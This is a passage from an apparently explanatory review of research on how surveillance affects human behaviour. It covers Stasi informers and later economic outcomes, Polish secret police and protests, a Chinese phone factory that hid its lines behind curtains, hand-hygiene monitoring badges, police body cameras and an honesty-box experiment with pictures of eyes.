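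The gap between surveys and experiments arises partly because surveys count how many people hold back, not how much each person does. The same was true of the Americans who avoided some search terms after the Snowden disclosures. If 40 people out of 100 each skip one sensitive search in ten, all 40 can truthfully say that they hold back, but the group's sensitive searches fall by only 4 percent.

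Penney's questions also made people think about surveillance and included it as a possible reason for changing their behaviour. In ordinary life they may forget about it, as one Pew respondent admitted doing. It is also easy to tell a researcher that you would be more careful, whereas giving up a search means doing without the answer.

The two methods also give different results on who is most affected. In Penney's survey, younger people reported stronger effects in every situation, and women reported stronger effects in the situations involving surveillance and a legal threat. Festic and colleagues found no sign that age or gender changed how a reminder affected people's comfort with sharing opinions. Women were less comfortable than men whether or not they saw a reminder. A woman who is generally uneasy about speaking online might well blame surveillance when a survey suggests it, which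 would explain Penney's result for women. This would not explain his result for young people, because in Switzerland older people felt less comfortable.

The surveys do have the advantage of addressing how people would behave if nobody collected their data. Latzer and colleagues implied this comparison when they asked people whether dataveillance made them hold back. It matters more than the effect of one extra news article, even if people are poor judges of how they would behave in such a life. Experimenters cannot make the comparison directly because they cannot randomly assign people to live without surveillance.

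## Secret police informers in East Germany and Poland

By the end of 1989, about one East German in a hundred was secretly reporting on friends, colleagues or neighbours to the Ministry for State Security, the Stasi. It had 173,081 informers and 90,257 regular staff, according to *The Economic Costs of Mass Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2015). East Germans had lived with this for almost forty years, far longer than any experiment could last. After the country joined West Germany in 1990, economists could examine whether people who had lived under heavier surveillance went on to earn less, start fewer businesses or take less part in politics.

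### An informer among friends

Stasi officers chose their informers themselves and usually turned volunteers away. They wanted people who would carry on with their normal lives and hear things that nobody would tell a stranger. A student could lose a university place or a worker a promotion because of a bad report, and relatives often got into trouble too. The Stasi also spread half-true stories to ruin people's reputations.

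East Germans knew that there were informers, but seldom who they were. They were also expected to follow a norm and could be punished for breaking it, so their situation roughly met the conditions of Foucault's theory of self-discipline. Historians disagree about how deeply this surveillance affected private life. Stefan Wolle describes a society torn by suspicion, while Jens Gieseke argues that the Stasi barely managed to intrude on families.

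### Neighbours across a district border

The main attempt to measure the damage is *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* by Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch (2019), published in the *Journal of the European Economic Association* in 2021. Every county they studied had informers, so they could not compare watched people with unwatched ones. But the number of active informers varied between counties from 1.2 to 10.3 per 1,000 people, averaging 3.8.

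Comparing all the counties directly could be misleading, because the Stasi may have recruited more informers where people were restless or the factories were important. Lichter and colleagues instead compared neighbouring counties on either side of district borders. East German districts could not make laws, but each Stasi district office decided how to watch its own territory, so these neighbours could have similar people, similar industries and the same laws, but different numbers of informers.

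Local trouble could still explain some of the difference. Neighbouring counties in different districts differed by an average of 1.5 informers per 1,000 people, but those in the same district still differed by 1.2. Lichter and colleagues therefore predicted the number of informers in each county from the average in the rest of its district. They used this average as an instrumental variable, which isolates the part of a difference that comes from an outside source.

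Suppose a county has six informers per 1,000 people, the other counties in its district average five, and those across the district border average three. A strike at the county's steelworks might explain why it has six rather than five. The method relies on the difference between five and three, which the strike is unlikely to explain.

The comparison is misleading if heavily watched districts also differed in some other way that affected people's later lives. Lichter and colleagues tested whether informer numbers in the 1980s were related to differences between the same neighbouring counties in the 1920s and 1930s, before the Stasi existed. They found no significant relationship with turnout, unemployment or self-employment. This is reassuring, but the estimates are imprecise. Unemployment in 1933 was 0.16 standard deviations higher in the counties that later had more informers, with a margin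 of error of more than 0.4 either way, so the counties may have differed somewhat from the start.

### Votes, jobs and wages

The data on people's lives come from a long-running German survey that began interviewing East Germans in June 1990 and kept interviewing them even if they moved. Lichter and colleagues matched each person to the county where they had lived before the Berlin Wall fell.

The table shows the estimated effect of 1.4 more informers per 1,000 people (one standard deviation). The first column of figures compares all counties with only basic adjustments, and the second gives the estimates that Lichter and colleagues prefer.

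| Outcome | All counties | Neighbours across district borders, with the instrument |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in strangers | +0.07 standard deviations | −0.10 |
| Political interest | −0.09 standard deviations | −0.26 |
| Political engagement | +0.05 standard deviations | −0.18 |
| Intention to vote | −0.01 standard deviations | −0.11 |
| Share of time unemployed | +0.5 percentage points | +1.4 |
| Chance of becoming self-employed | No difference | −1.6 percentage points |
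| Monthly income of people in work | −4 percent | −5 percent |

A fall of 0.10 standard deviations would move a person of average trust to about the 46th percentile, and a fall of 0.26 would move someone of average political interest to about the 40th. The intention to vote fell by 4.5 percentage points, and income fell by 84 euros a month. People from the more heavily watched counties also had 0.28 fewer years of education.

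In the simple comparison, people from heavily watched counties trusted strangers slightly more than other people did. Lichter and colleagues think this may be because the Stasi placed more informers where trust and economic prospects were already better. That is possible, but the evidence that surveillance reduced trust then depends on the border comparison being sound.

Lichter and colleagues conclude that the damage dates from the Stasi's time and not from later revelations about it. The timing supports this conclusion for politics. Political interest and engagement were already lower in the heavily watched counties from 1990 to 1992, and so was turnout in the 1990 elections. Effects on unemployment and income appeared by the mid-1990s. The timing is less clear for trust, because the survey had no question about trust in strangers until 2003. East Germans had been able to read their own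 Stasi files since 1992, and anyone who found a friend's reports there had a new reason for distrust.

Lichter and colleagues also calculate that the Stasi could account for up to about half of the economic gap between East and West Germany. They assume that the pattern among counties with more and fewer informers extends to a county with none. No such county existed, so the figure is little more than a guess.

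### Businesses and patents

Self-employment is the outcome that bears most directly on whether surveillance discourages people from starting things, but the evidence for an effect on it is the weakest of the main results. The effect fell just short of statistical significance in two stricter tests, one of which allows for the small number of districts. It also disappeared in the smaller group of people who had answered all the questions about trust and politics.

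In *Regional trajectories of entrepreneurship*, Fritsch, Kristalova and Wyrwich (2020) compared East and West German regions and were surprised to find that socialism had no long-run negative effect on entrepreneurship. Heavily watched counties could still have fallen behind other parts of the East. But if surveillance did hold back new businesses, something else must have made up for it.

The 2015 version of the Stasi study also covered patents, using a different method that compared each county with its own prewar record. Lichter and colleagues estimated that one standard deviation less spying would have meant 2.4 more patents per 100,000 people in 2005, an increase of about 20 percent. The effect was absent in the first years after reunification and began to appear only in 1997. Slow damage to education might explain the delay, but so might anything else that drew inventive firms to some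 counties in the 1990s.

Lichter and colleagues left patents out of the 2019 version. *The long-lasting impact of historical shocks on innovation activity* (Fritsch, Greve and Wyrwich, 2025) examines German patenting, but it studies division and reunification as a whole, so its results cannot separate the effect of the Stasi from that of the planned economy. The 20 percent figure is therefore a reason to investigate further, but it is too weak to use as an estimate of surveillance's effect on invention.

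### Savers who avoid debt

Surveillance may also have made people more conventional, whether or not it reduced their trust. *Big Brother Watches You (Even When He's Dead)* (D'Acunto, Schnorpfeil and Weber, 2022) tested this with the same survey and similar pairs of counties. One standard deviation more surveillance made people 3.6 percentage points more likely to hold fixed-interest savings, an increase of a third, and 3.2 points less likely to have a loan other than a mortgage. They also described themselves as less impulsive and somewhat less inquisitive.

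Some of these answers were given almost thirty years after the Stasi ended, which fits Foucault's prediction that discipline outlasts the watching. People who avoid debt may also be less likely to start a business, though the data are about household loans. D'Acunto and colleagues found no difference in people's willingness to take risks, so the results don't seem to reflect a general fear of risk.

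However, their standard of conformity changes from one outcome to the next. They count staying away from church as conformity because the communist state disapproved of religion, saving because thrift is an old German virtue, and eating meat because people were used to it. With so many norms to choose from, almost any cautious habit could count as conformity.

*Surveillance and Self-Control* (Cobb-Clark, Dahmann and colleagues, 2023) finds that former East Germans have substantially more self-control than West Germans, and presents evidence that surveillance may be a reason. But the two countries also differed in many other ways.

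The two teams that compared counties also disagree with each other. D'Acunto and colleagues found no effect on trust, household income or higher education. They found that surveillance made extreme political views less common, while Lichter and colleagues found weak evidence that it made them more common. On migration, the 2015 version of the Stasi study found that heavily watched counties lost more people after the Wall fell, the 2019 version found no significant effect on whether people moved away, and D'Acunto and colleagues found that these counties lost fewer people.

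Some of the disagreement may arise because D'Acunto and colleagues studied only heads of households and included later survey years. They also did not use the instrument. Even so, results that vary this much with reasonable changes in sample and method deserve less confidence than their significance tests suggest. The fall in political participation is the most reliable result, because it appeared soon after the Stasi's end and official turnout figures support it.

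### More officers, more strikes

In communist Poland, surveillance may have had the opposite effect on politics. In *Does State Repression Spark Protests?*, Hager and Krakowski (2022) studied 297 municipalities in Upper Silesia, an industrial region in the south. They compared the number of secret police officers in each municipality with 276 strikes and protests between 1980 and 1986 by Solidarność, the independent trade union that eventually helped bring down the regime.

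Hager and Krakowski also looked for quieter resistance, which they called sabotage. The state expected people to give up some Saturdays for unpaid work, such as cleaning streets, but many signed the attendance list and then did very little. The researchers treated a low value of work per person as a sign of sabotage.

Each additional officer was associated with 0.09 standard deviations more protest and 0.07 less sabotage. Because the police may have sent officers to places where they expected trouble, Hager and Krakowski used Catholic priests as an instrument. In the regime's early years, the secret police had blackmailed or persuaded some priests to spy on their parishioners and help recruit informers. The Church decided where priests served, usually to fill a vacancy, so whether a town got a priest whom the police could corrupt should have had little to do with how rebellious it was.

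This analysis originally supported the link with protest, but Hager and Krakowski (2024) reported in a correction to *Does State Repression Spark Protests?* that they had included their control variables in only one of its two stages. With the controls in both, the estimated effect on protest fell from 0.15 to 0.04 standard deviations per officer and was no longer significant, while the effect on sabotage became stronger. They point out that the corrected analysis has few observations and that they have other evidence. The corrected estimate's range of uncertainty includes both zero and the original 0.09, so it neither confirms nor refutes their claim. Without this analysis's support, though, they have a much weaker answer to the objection that trouble attracted the police.

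### Why watching might provoke people

Hager and Krakowski offer two explanations for how surveillance could lead to protest. The first is anger. In 62 testimonies by dissidents, anger was the emotion most closely connected with surveillance, and some interviewees recalled that it had helped them overcome their fear.

The second is that people needed to prove they were not informers. In 1977 Kazimierz Świtoń joined a Catholic society in Katowice without knowing that it was home to an opposition group. The group's members suspected him of working for the police, so they asked him to take part in a public hunger strike and let him into the group once he agreed. An informer could easily have criticised the government in private, but open defiance took enough sacrifice to be convincing. It also showed other people that they were not alone.

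According to Hager and Krakowski, sabotage fell because protesters wanted to give the police no excuse to attack them. Solidarność leaders discouraged drinking and damage, and checked that members turned up for Saturday work. But the figures on Saturday work cover 1975 to 1979, before Solidarność existed. Hager and Krakowski show that protests in the 1970s were also more common where there were more officers, which gives their explanation a little support. A simpler explanation is that people worked harder when they thought someone might report them. Saturday work was officially voluntary, so this would be closer to a chilling effect than to deterrence, though in practice the authorities treated the work as compulsory.

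Hager and Krakowski doubt that fear mattered much, since it did not stand out in the testimonies. But the testimonies came from dissidents, who had acted despite any fear they felt. People too frightened to join a strike had little reason to leave a testimony about it.

Fear and defiance can also exist in the same person. The activist Eugeniusz Gatnar knew the secret police were following him, so he reminded himself not to cross the road on a red light and to validate his tram ticket, but he went on opposing the regime. If many people reacted the same way, strikes could have increased while shirking declined.

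Hager and Krakowski think surveillance provokes protest only if it is fairly open, covers much of life and continues for years. They also credit Solidarność, without which the anger might have produced only a few scattered protests. The warning in the Kazakhstan experiment made people more reluctant to answer political questions. It was a few lines of text that each person read alone, so it gave them no such movement to join.

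### Which effects depend on informers

Some of the harm in East Germany came from the watchers being friends and coworkers. Lichter and colleagues expect electronic surveillance to do less damage to trust between people, though it could still reduce trust in institutions. To see how much trust and political participation mattered, they repeated their analysis holding both constant. The effect on education almost disappeared and the effect on unemployment fell by more than half, but about three quarters of the effect on income remained. This analysis can't rule out that people trusted others less because they had lost their jobs.

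In Poland, the pressure to prove one's loyalty depended even more directly on informers. If cameras or other machines replaced human watchers altogether, nobody would need to go on hunger strike to prove that he was not an informer. Hager and Krakowski suspect that digital surveillance provokes less resistance partly for this reason and partly because it is harder to see and easier to escape, but they call this speculative. Surveillance that people knew about and could not escape might still make them angry.

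The effects of punishment are harder to separate from those of being watched. Lichter and colleagues' results hardly changed when they controlled for political arrests, but they could not control for bans from universities and good jobs. Instead they argued that if such bans explained the loss of education, people born between 1960 and 1973 should have lost the least, because they were young enough to catch up after 1990. This group lost the most, about 0.4 years. But many of them reached university age in the 1980s, when the Stasi could still block their applications, and those who had jobs and children by 1990 may not have gone back to study even though the bans had ended.

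All of the economic results concern people who were no longer being watched. East Germany's planned economy left little room for private business, so the self-employment figures show what people did after the Stasi had gone, not what they would have tried under it. Losses were smaller among the original respondents' children, who were born in 1974 or later. They had lived under the Stasi only as children and chose careers after it was gone.

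## Observed work in a phone factory and in hospitals

To study how people behave when watched, Bernstein (2012, *The Transparency Paradox*) chose a factory where workers could hardly avoid being seen. The plant was in southern China and belonged to a company he gives the pseudonym Precision. It employed 14,000 people and could make about 4% of the mobile phones sold worldwide. Managers could see right across factory floors as long as several football pitches. The colour of a worker's hat showed her job and rank, and computers reported every line's output to managers and customers as it happened.

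Precision's managers believed good ideas would spread faster if everyone could see everyone else's work. Bernstein had some reason to doubt this, because earlier factory studies had described workers hiding what they did from supervisors.

### Tricks that managers never saw

Bernstein would have stood out on the factory floor, so he recruited three students who had grown up in China to take ordinary jobs there. Only three senior managers knew who they were. The students slept in the dormitories, assembled phones for up to twelve hours a day, and used their breaks to record what they had noticed.

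Their workmates soon taught them the official way to do the job, for when managers were nearby, and a faster way for the rest of the time. One task was to put bar-code stickers on small metal covers and fit these onto circuit boards. The official method was to do this one cover at a time, then take every board out again to scan its sticker. The workers instead scanned the stickers while they were still on the roll and stuck them on in batches, which one student thought was at least four times as fast. Other workers cut the fingertips off their protective gloves to handle small parts more easily.

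The open floor made hiding easier, because workers could spot a manager's hat long before he reached them. Line supporters, who were junior supervisors, kept watch and warned the others. They called this *fang shao*, a phrase for the person who watches for police during a crime. The suggestion box on every line stayed empty.

The workers earned a flat rate per shift, so they gained no money by working faster. Bentham thought inspection was most useful with workers like these, who have no stake in the result. But the factory workers wanted to meet their targets without trouble, and the official methods were often too slow for that.

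The workers could have told the managers about their improvements, but they thought it would be too much trouble. A training coordinator who had started on the assembly line explained that managers would ask how much an idea was worth, and the workers had no data to show them. Like the publisher in Schauer's theory who drops a true story, a worker may hide a good method because it would be too hard to prove that it works.

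The tricks broke written procedures, so a manager who stopped them would be deterring a forbidden act, which is not strictly a chilling effect. Yet Precision's senior managers were constantly looking for ways to raise productivity, and observation made people follow the rules when breaking them would have been better for the company.

Some of what the workers hid was less useful to the company. They put two people at stations meant for one and sent the extra workers away when an important visitor came. On one line, the whiteboard showed an output of 240 devices for every hour, but the man who wrote the figure never checked it against the computer. Managers who relied on that board could not have learned when the line was falling behind.

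### Two curtained lines

Bernstein returned about ten months later with two new students, planning to test the effect of making work even more visible. He asked the factory's engineers to hang a curtain between a test line and its neighbour so that the two lines would not influence each other. A worker remarked that the workers could be much more productive if curtains closed off the whole line, and Bernstein decided to test her idea instead of his own.

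He randomly chose two of 16 lines that made nearly identical plug-in devices for mobile internet to work behind curtains. Each line had a day crew and a night crew, so four crews worked behind curtains and 28 did not. The curtains stayed up from the end of June to the end of November 2009. The table shows how many defect-free devices the lines made per hour before and after the curtains went up.

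| Shift | Curtained lines | Other lines | Gain compared with other lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 216.0 → 240.0 | 219.1 → 218.2 | 24.9 (12 percent) |
| Day | 220.1 → 233.1 | 219.2 → 215.4 | 16.8 (8 percent) |
| Night | 211.7 → 246.9 | 218.9 → 220.9 | 33.2 (16 percent) |

Bernstein wrote that output rose by "as much as" 10 to 15 percent, though people often quote that range as the gain itself. When he allowed for lasting differences between individual lines, the gain was between 14.5 and 16.7 devices an hour, or 7 to 8 percent. In his most cautious test, he used only one average per line from before the curtains and one from after, and found a gain of 21 devices, with a range of uncertainty from about 1 to 19 percent. The curtains probably raised output, but two lines are too few to say by how much.

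These figures also measure output per line, not per worker. If the curtains made it easier to keep extra people at busy stations, a line could have produced more without anyone working more efficiently.

### Why output rose

The workers credited three changes about equally: they could fix temporary problems themselves, try out new ideas, and work with fewer interruptions.

Before the curtains went up, managers might blame workers who left their stations to help with a bottleneck. Behind the curtains, workers moved to wherever work was piling up and used quiet periods to learn their neighbours' jobs. One line supporter asked everyone to copy down the English error messages on their screens. With an engineer's help, he translated them and posted the translations next to the computers. Workers could then deal with simple faults that had previously stopped the line until an engineer arrived.

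The students counted 16 new methods that workers tried in the first week. Some were new ideas, but the workers had thought of others earlier and had not dared to try them. These older ideas are the study's best evidence that observation had prevented attempts. Without a similar count from a line that had no curtain, though, it is hard to know whether 16 is a lot. Bernstein later reported in *The Transparency Trap* (Harvard Business Review, 2014) that employees who feel exposed usually conceal unconventional behaviour, and sometimes stop experimenting altogether.

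The part of the gain that came from fewer interruptions had little to do with experimentation. Passing engineers used to stop to chat and play with the devices, and the workers had to make sure that nobody broke one or walked off with it. A camera would not have distracted them like this, so we can learn little about surveillance by machines from this part of the gain. The workers had no way of measuring how much each cause contributed, but if their estimates were right, trying new ideas raised output by about 4 percent.

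Managers also kept watching the results. Computers counted every finished device, and engineers could see when a line stopped. Workers inside the curtains saw more of what their colleagues were doing than before, because nobody there had to disguise it any more. The curtains only prevented other people from judging each step before the workers could show whether it worked.

### Other explanations for the gain

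The workers may have sped up because they felt someone was taking an interest in them. Psychologists call this a Hawthorne effect, after the American factory where researchers reported it in the 1920s. Bernstein's main safeguard against this was that the night crews believed the curtains were for something the day crews were doing. But the crews swapped shifts about once a month, so a crew that worked nights in July worked days in August and could see that nothing special was going on.

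After about a month, the company's analysts also noticed the higher output, and many people came inside the curtains to find out why. By then the workers must have known that their lines were attracting attention. The curtained lines stayed ahead for five months, which is a better argument against a novelty effect.

Team spirit is harder to rule out. The worker who suggested the curtains said afterwards that she had hoped they would make the line more like a team, and the curtained lines soon became the loudest in the group. Bernstein judged from his students' reports that privacy mattered more, but the experiment could not separate the two effects. Clear plastic sheets around some other lines would have helped, because they would have enclosed the team and kept passers-by out while leaving the workers visible.

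Taking the curtains down again would have been another useful test, but managers did not want to disturb production before the winter holidays, and by December the factory was changing its products.

Bernstein studied only one factory, and his students thought that Chinese manners made workers especially reluctant to correct a superior's method in public. He also tested privacy for groups, which may not work like privacy for individuals. He cites a study by Mas and Moretti in which supermarket cashiers worked faster when a more productive colleague could see them. But a cashier has little opportunity to invent new methods, and a colleague is less likely than a manager to punish her for doing something differently.

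### Badges that counted hand-washing

The correct procedure for hand hygiene is well known, so hospitals don't want nurses to experiment with it. But caregivers follow it less than half the time, and a nurse may need to clean her hands up to 100 times in a twelve-hour shift. Hand hygiene is therefore a good test of how observation changes behaviour when the watcher's rule is clearly right.

*Motivating Process Compliance Through Individual Electronic Monitoring* (Staats, Dai and colleagues, 2017) studied 71 units in 42 American hospitals, where more than 5,200 caregivers wore badges that recorded when they used a hand sanitiser dispenser. The units introduced the badges at different times over three years, so the researchers could separate the badges' effect from general trends, such as a public hygiene campaign.

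When the tracking began, dispenser use rose from 28.4 to 46 times a day per bed, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Hospital Hand-Washing*. Staff without badges did not change their habits. Use kept rising until the twentieth month, then declined, and after three years it was back to its level in the first month of tracking. That was still far above the level before the badges, and the researchers calculated that at that rate of decline the whole gain would take ten years to disappear.

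Staats and colleagues told a medical conference in 2015 that hand-washing fell below its pre-monitoring level in the nine units that stopped tracking individuals. The size of the fall is less clear. UCLA Anderson Review gives 35 uses a day before the study and 28.4 after monitoring ended, but it also gives 28.4 as the starting figure for the whole study, so one of these numbers may be a mistake.

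The researchers suggest that monitoring "crowded out" the caregivers' own motivation. A nurse who used to clean her hands for her patients' sake may have come to do it because she was monitored, and so had less reason to do it once monitoring ended. But the hospitals did not choose the nine units at random, and units that gave up monitoring may have had other problems. Nurses may also have taken the end of monitoring as a sign that their managers no longer cared about hygiene.

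The dispensers also measure hand-washing imperfectly. A nurse who usually washed at a sink might have switched to the dispenser while using it counted in her favour, then switched back later. This could explain part of the rise and the later return to the old level, but not a fall below that level.

### Did they adopt the watcher's norm?

The nine units are a test of Foucault's prediction that self-discipline outlasts the watching. Conditions in the hospitals favoured that outcome. The caregivers knew about the badges and what their managers expected, many wore the badges for years, and most had presumably believed beforehand that hand hygiene mattered. If observation turned the rule into a habit, at least some of the improvement should have lasted after the watching stopped.

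A defender of Foucault could reply that the badges recorded constantly, so the caregivers never had to wonder whether someone was watching. This would explain why the badges failed to train them only if people learn better from uncertainty than from constant observation. The defender could also reply that many of the caregivers may never have faced a penalty. This point is more serious, because the effect of the badges may have depended on what managers did with the data.

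Hand-washing also declined during the second half of the study, while the monitoring continued. Habituation could explain this, but that would still count against Foucault's theory. In *Out of sight, out of mind*, Vaisman, Bannerman and Matelski (2020) compared electronic monitoring of hand hygiene with visits from human auditors and found that the effect of an auditor's presence did not last long either.

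The phone workers knew the official methods well enough to perform them whenever a manager appeared, and dropped them when the manager left. They had learned what a good worker was supposed to look like, but they didn't accept that the official methods were the best way to work.

These results are hard to reconcile with D'Acunto and colleagues' finding that East Germans from heavily watched counties were still more conventional decades later. Perhaps surveillance that affects a person's whole life, often from childhood, can shape her character in a way that wearing a badge at work does not. One advantage of the hospital study is that its researchers measured the same behaviour before, during and after the monitoring, which nobody could do for East Germany.

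Monitoring also had a larger effect in units where hand hygiene was already a strong social norm. It seems to have helped people do what their colleagues already expected of them. This fits Penney's theory of conformity better than the idea that the watcher creates the norm.

### Familiar tasks and new ones

In 1965 the psychologist Robert Zajonc proposed that the presence of other people strengthens a person's dominant response, the thing she is most likely to do in a given situation. Seitchik and colleagues (2016) explain that this response is usually right when a task is simple or well practised, and usually wrong when it is complex or new. A pianist should therefore play a familiar piece better in front of an audience, but make more mistakes in one she has just started learning.

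Bond and Titus (1983), in *Social facilitation*, combined the results of 241 studies with nearly 24,000 participants. The presence of others made people faster at simple tasks, but slower and less accurate at complex ones. Accuracy on simple tasks improved slightly at most, and that could be because researchers didn't publish studies that found no effect.

The effects were small. The presence of others typically explained 0.3 to 3 percent of the variation in performance, a correlation of about 0.05 to 0.17. van Meurs, Greve and Strauss later reviewed 82 studies of physical tasks involving 7,008 people. People generally did better at tasks of strength or endurance when others were present, but the pattern differed for tasks that required coordination under time pressure.

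In many of these studies, other people were simply in the room, which is not the same as surveillance. In one experiment with 45 students, those who worked in front of two spectators relied more on practised responses than those who worked alone. Two people who were present but not watching had no such effect. The expectation of being judged may therefore matter more than having other people present.

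Zajonc's theory could explain why observed workers avoid experiments, since an untried method is not a dominant response. But it does not explain the phone factory very well. The workers had used their tricks every day for months, so the tricks should have been their dominant responses, and a manager's presence should have made them use the tricks more. Instead they switched to the slower official method, which, as Bernstein points out, was a deliberate strategy. Stage fright would probably fade with familiarity, but workers have reason to keep hiding things as long as managers punish what they see.

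### The average effect of monitoring at work

On average, electronic monitoring seems to make almost no difference to staff performance, though most employers who use it hope for an improvement. Siegel, König and Lazar (2022), in *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees’ job satisfaction, stress, performance*, combined 70 samples of people in workplaces and laboratories and found a correlation of −0.01 between monitoring and performance, with a range of uncertainty from −0.06 to 0.03. They left out studies of hand hygiene because it is a single, well-defined behaviour, unlike most jobs.

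Monitored workers were slightly less satisfied with their jobs (a correlation of −0.10) and slightly more stressed (0.11). If an employer monitored half its workforce, a correlation of 0.11 would mean that the average monitored worker was more stressed than about 59 percent of unmonitored workers. The correlation with stress was 0.16 in workplaces and zero in laboratories, perhaps because a student who spends a few minutes on a task has little to lose. But most of the workplace studies were not experiments, and employers may monitor stressful jobs more.

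The same problem affects the finding that monitored workers misbehaved slightly more (0.09), for example by wasting time on the internet. They may have been retaliating against employers who did not trust them, or the employers may have installed monitoring because workers were already misbehaving.

Another team's early results were more favourable to employers. In *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers*, Ravid, White and colleagues (2020) found a correlation of 0.11 between monitoring and performance on the main tasks of a job. The correlation was 0.20 when the stated purpose was administration or safety, and −0.05 when employers gave no purpose. They later published a larger version, in which they found no evidence that monitoring improves performance.

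Explaining the purpose of monitoring may not make it less stressful either. In *An expanded view on electronic monitoring*, Siegel, König and Jörg (2025) surveyed blue-collar workers in 29 German organisations and found that those monitored more were also more stressed. They detected no difference based on whether workers thought the monitoring was meant to help or control them, or whether supervisors involved them in decisions.

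Monitoring can raise some workers' performance and lower others' even if its average effect is zero. Liu, Zhou and Nian argue in *Human Resource Management* that monitoring makes workers feel like objects. In their account, some become hostile and perform worse, while others respond to the pressure by tackling problems and perform better. Their evidence comes from an online experiment, a workplace survey, and a ten-day diary study of 96 people. Zajonc's theory suggests that monitoring may also speed up routine work and slow down difficult work, so studies that combine the two could find no overall effect.

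Neither meta-analysis measured creativity or how often people tried something new. The closest outcome was learning, which Ravid and colleagues' 2020 version covered with only five samples. The correlation between monitoring and learning was −0.01 (range −0.10 to 0.09). Many of the workplace studies also took place in call centres, where the work is so standardised that employees have few chances to experiment even when nobody is listening.

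## Body cameras, pictures of eyes and cameras at home

Call-centre staff mostly follow a script, but police officers decide many times a day whether to warn, arrest or restrain someone. In the mid-2010s, after bystanders filmed several shootings by American police, many people hoped that cameras on officers' uniforms would improve these decisions. The police department in Washington, DC, agreed to a test that assigned cameras to officers by lottery.

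Yokum, Ravishankar and Coppock published the results in 2019 as *A randomized control trial evaluating the effects of police body-worn cameras*. The lottery assigned 1,189 of the 2,224 officers to wear cameras and the other 1,035 to go without. The researchers published their plan of analysis before they had the results, then compared the two groups over about seven months in each police district. Officers in the camera group uploaded about 665 videos each per year and the others 14, so most officers kept to their assigned groups.

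The cameras had no detectable effect on how officers behaved. The best estimate is 74 more uses of force a year per 1,000 officers, with an uncertainty range of 97 fewer to 245 more. For complaints from the public, the estimate is 57 more, with a range of 23 fewer to 137 more. Even at the low end of that range, cameras would have prevented only about one complaint a year for every 43 officers.

There is also little sign that cameras have had a chilling effect on proper police work, with officers who fear criticism no longer looking for problems. *Body-worn cameras' effects on police officers and citizen behavior* (Lum, Koper and colleagues, 2020) combined the results of 30 studies. Officers with cameras started 3.8 percent more activities on their own initiative and made 3.9 percent fewer arrests, but neither difference was statistically significant.

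### An earlier success in Rialto

The first randomised trial had been far more encouraging. Ariel, Farrar and Sutherland (2014), in *The Effect of Police Body-Worn Cameras on Use of Force*, studied all 54 frontline officers in Rialto, a Californian city of 100,000 people. Over a year, they randomly assigned 988 shifts, rather than individual officers, to have cameras or not. Officers used force 17 times in shifts without cameras and 8 times in shifts with them. Complaints against the whole department fell from 24 in the previous year to 3.

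These numbers are weaker evidence than they look. With only 25 uses of force, chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in nine. The range of uncertainty in the main analysis included no effect, though another calculation by the researchers gave a significant result. Two of the three complaints came from shifts with cameras, so the fall in complaints appears only in the comparison with earlier years. Complaints had already dropped from 51 to 24 in the year before the trial.

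Ariel and colleagues suggested that the cameras also improved behaviour in shifts without them, because the same officers worked both kinds of shift. They called this learning, which resembles Foucault's self-discipline. But an officer who would be wearing a camera again the next day also had a practical reason to be careful without one.

In Washington, about a third of calls brought together officers with cameras and officers without them, so the cameras could have influenced both groups there too. If they had, force and complaints should have fallen in both groups once the cameras arrived. Yokum and colleagues checked and found no such drop.

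Later trials also failed to repeat Rialto's success. *Wearing Body Cameras Increases Assaults Against Officers* (2016) combined ten trials and found no overall reduction in force. Ariel's team suggested that officers with cameras might become so self-conscious that they hesitated to take control of a dangerous situation. That would be a chilling effect on lawful force, and officers would get hurt as a result. But when Lum and colleagues combined the evidence on assaults and resistance, they estimated an increase of 16 percent, with enough uncertainty that there may have been no change.

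Lum and colleagues estimated that cameras reduced police use of force by 7 percent, with a range from a 20 percent fall to an 8 percent rise. Complaints fell by 17 percent, which was just statistically significant. Officers may have become more polite, or people may have been less willing to complain once they knew a recording existed. Jefferys, Crubaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis Findings*, found that force fell by 11 percent and complaints by 18 percent, but neither result was statistically significant. Ten of their 18 studies were about cameras, and the rest covered other police reforms.

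### Why the cameras changed so little

One possible reason is that Washington's police were already on camera, since residents often film them on their phones and there are security cameras all over the city. Yokum and colleagues therefore looked separately at force used at night, when other cameras are less likely to capture it, and again found no effect. This counts against the explanation, but the researchers had not planned the test in advance, and there may still be plenty of people with phones on the street at night.

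The chance that anyone would watch the footage may matter more. At 665 videos per officer and 11 minutes per video, the camera group produced about 145,000 hours of footage a year. Watching all of it would have taken more than 70 people working full time. Officers, like Bentham's prisoners, can learn how strict the inspection really is, and these officers could reasonably expect that nobody would watch an ordinary encounter unless someone complained.

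Yokum and colleagues don't report how often supervisors reviewed footage or punished anyone because of it, so their trial can't confirm this explanation. The contrast with Rialto is suggestive, because officers there had more reason to think that someone would notice what they did. The department had only 115 sworn officers, and its police chief, William Farrar, ran the experiment himself and co-wrote the study. Officers also routinely watched their own recordings.

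Cameras can also only influence people who are thinking about them. Lum and colleagues cite three studies in which most members of the public did not remember whether the officer they met had worn one. In Rialto, alcohol played a part in more than half of the incidents in which police used force, and officers reported that they were nearly always responding to force from someone else. A drunk person fighting an officer is unlikely to be thinking about the camera, and the officer may not be either.

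The force figures in both cities came from officers' own reports, which may hide some of the cameras' effect. An officer who knows a recording exists may report a shove he would once have left out. If cameras made officers gentler but also more honest, the two effects could cancel out in the statistics. Yokum and colleagues doubt that cameras greatly reduced unreported force while leaving reported force unchanged, but they had no data to test this.

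### Eyes above an honesty box

A well-known experiment suggested that even a picture of eyes makes people behave better. *Cues of being watched enhance cooperation in a real-world setting* (Bateson, Nettle and Roberts, 2006) studied a coffee room at Newcastle University where 48 staff and students could pay for drinks by putting money in a box. For ten weeks, the picture on the price list alternated weekly between eyes and flowers. People paid 2.76 times as much per litre of milk used in the weeks with eyes.

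The sums were tiny. The box took in 42 pence per litre of milk in the weeks with eyes and 15 pence in the other weeks. A coffee cost 50 pence, so unless people used a very large amount of milk in each drink, hardly anyone was paying in either condition. If the department used ten litres a week (an assumed figure), the difference came to £2.66 a week, or about five coffees, which one conscientious colleague could have paid for.

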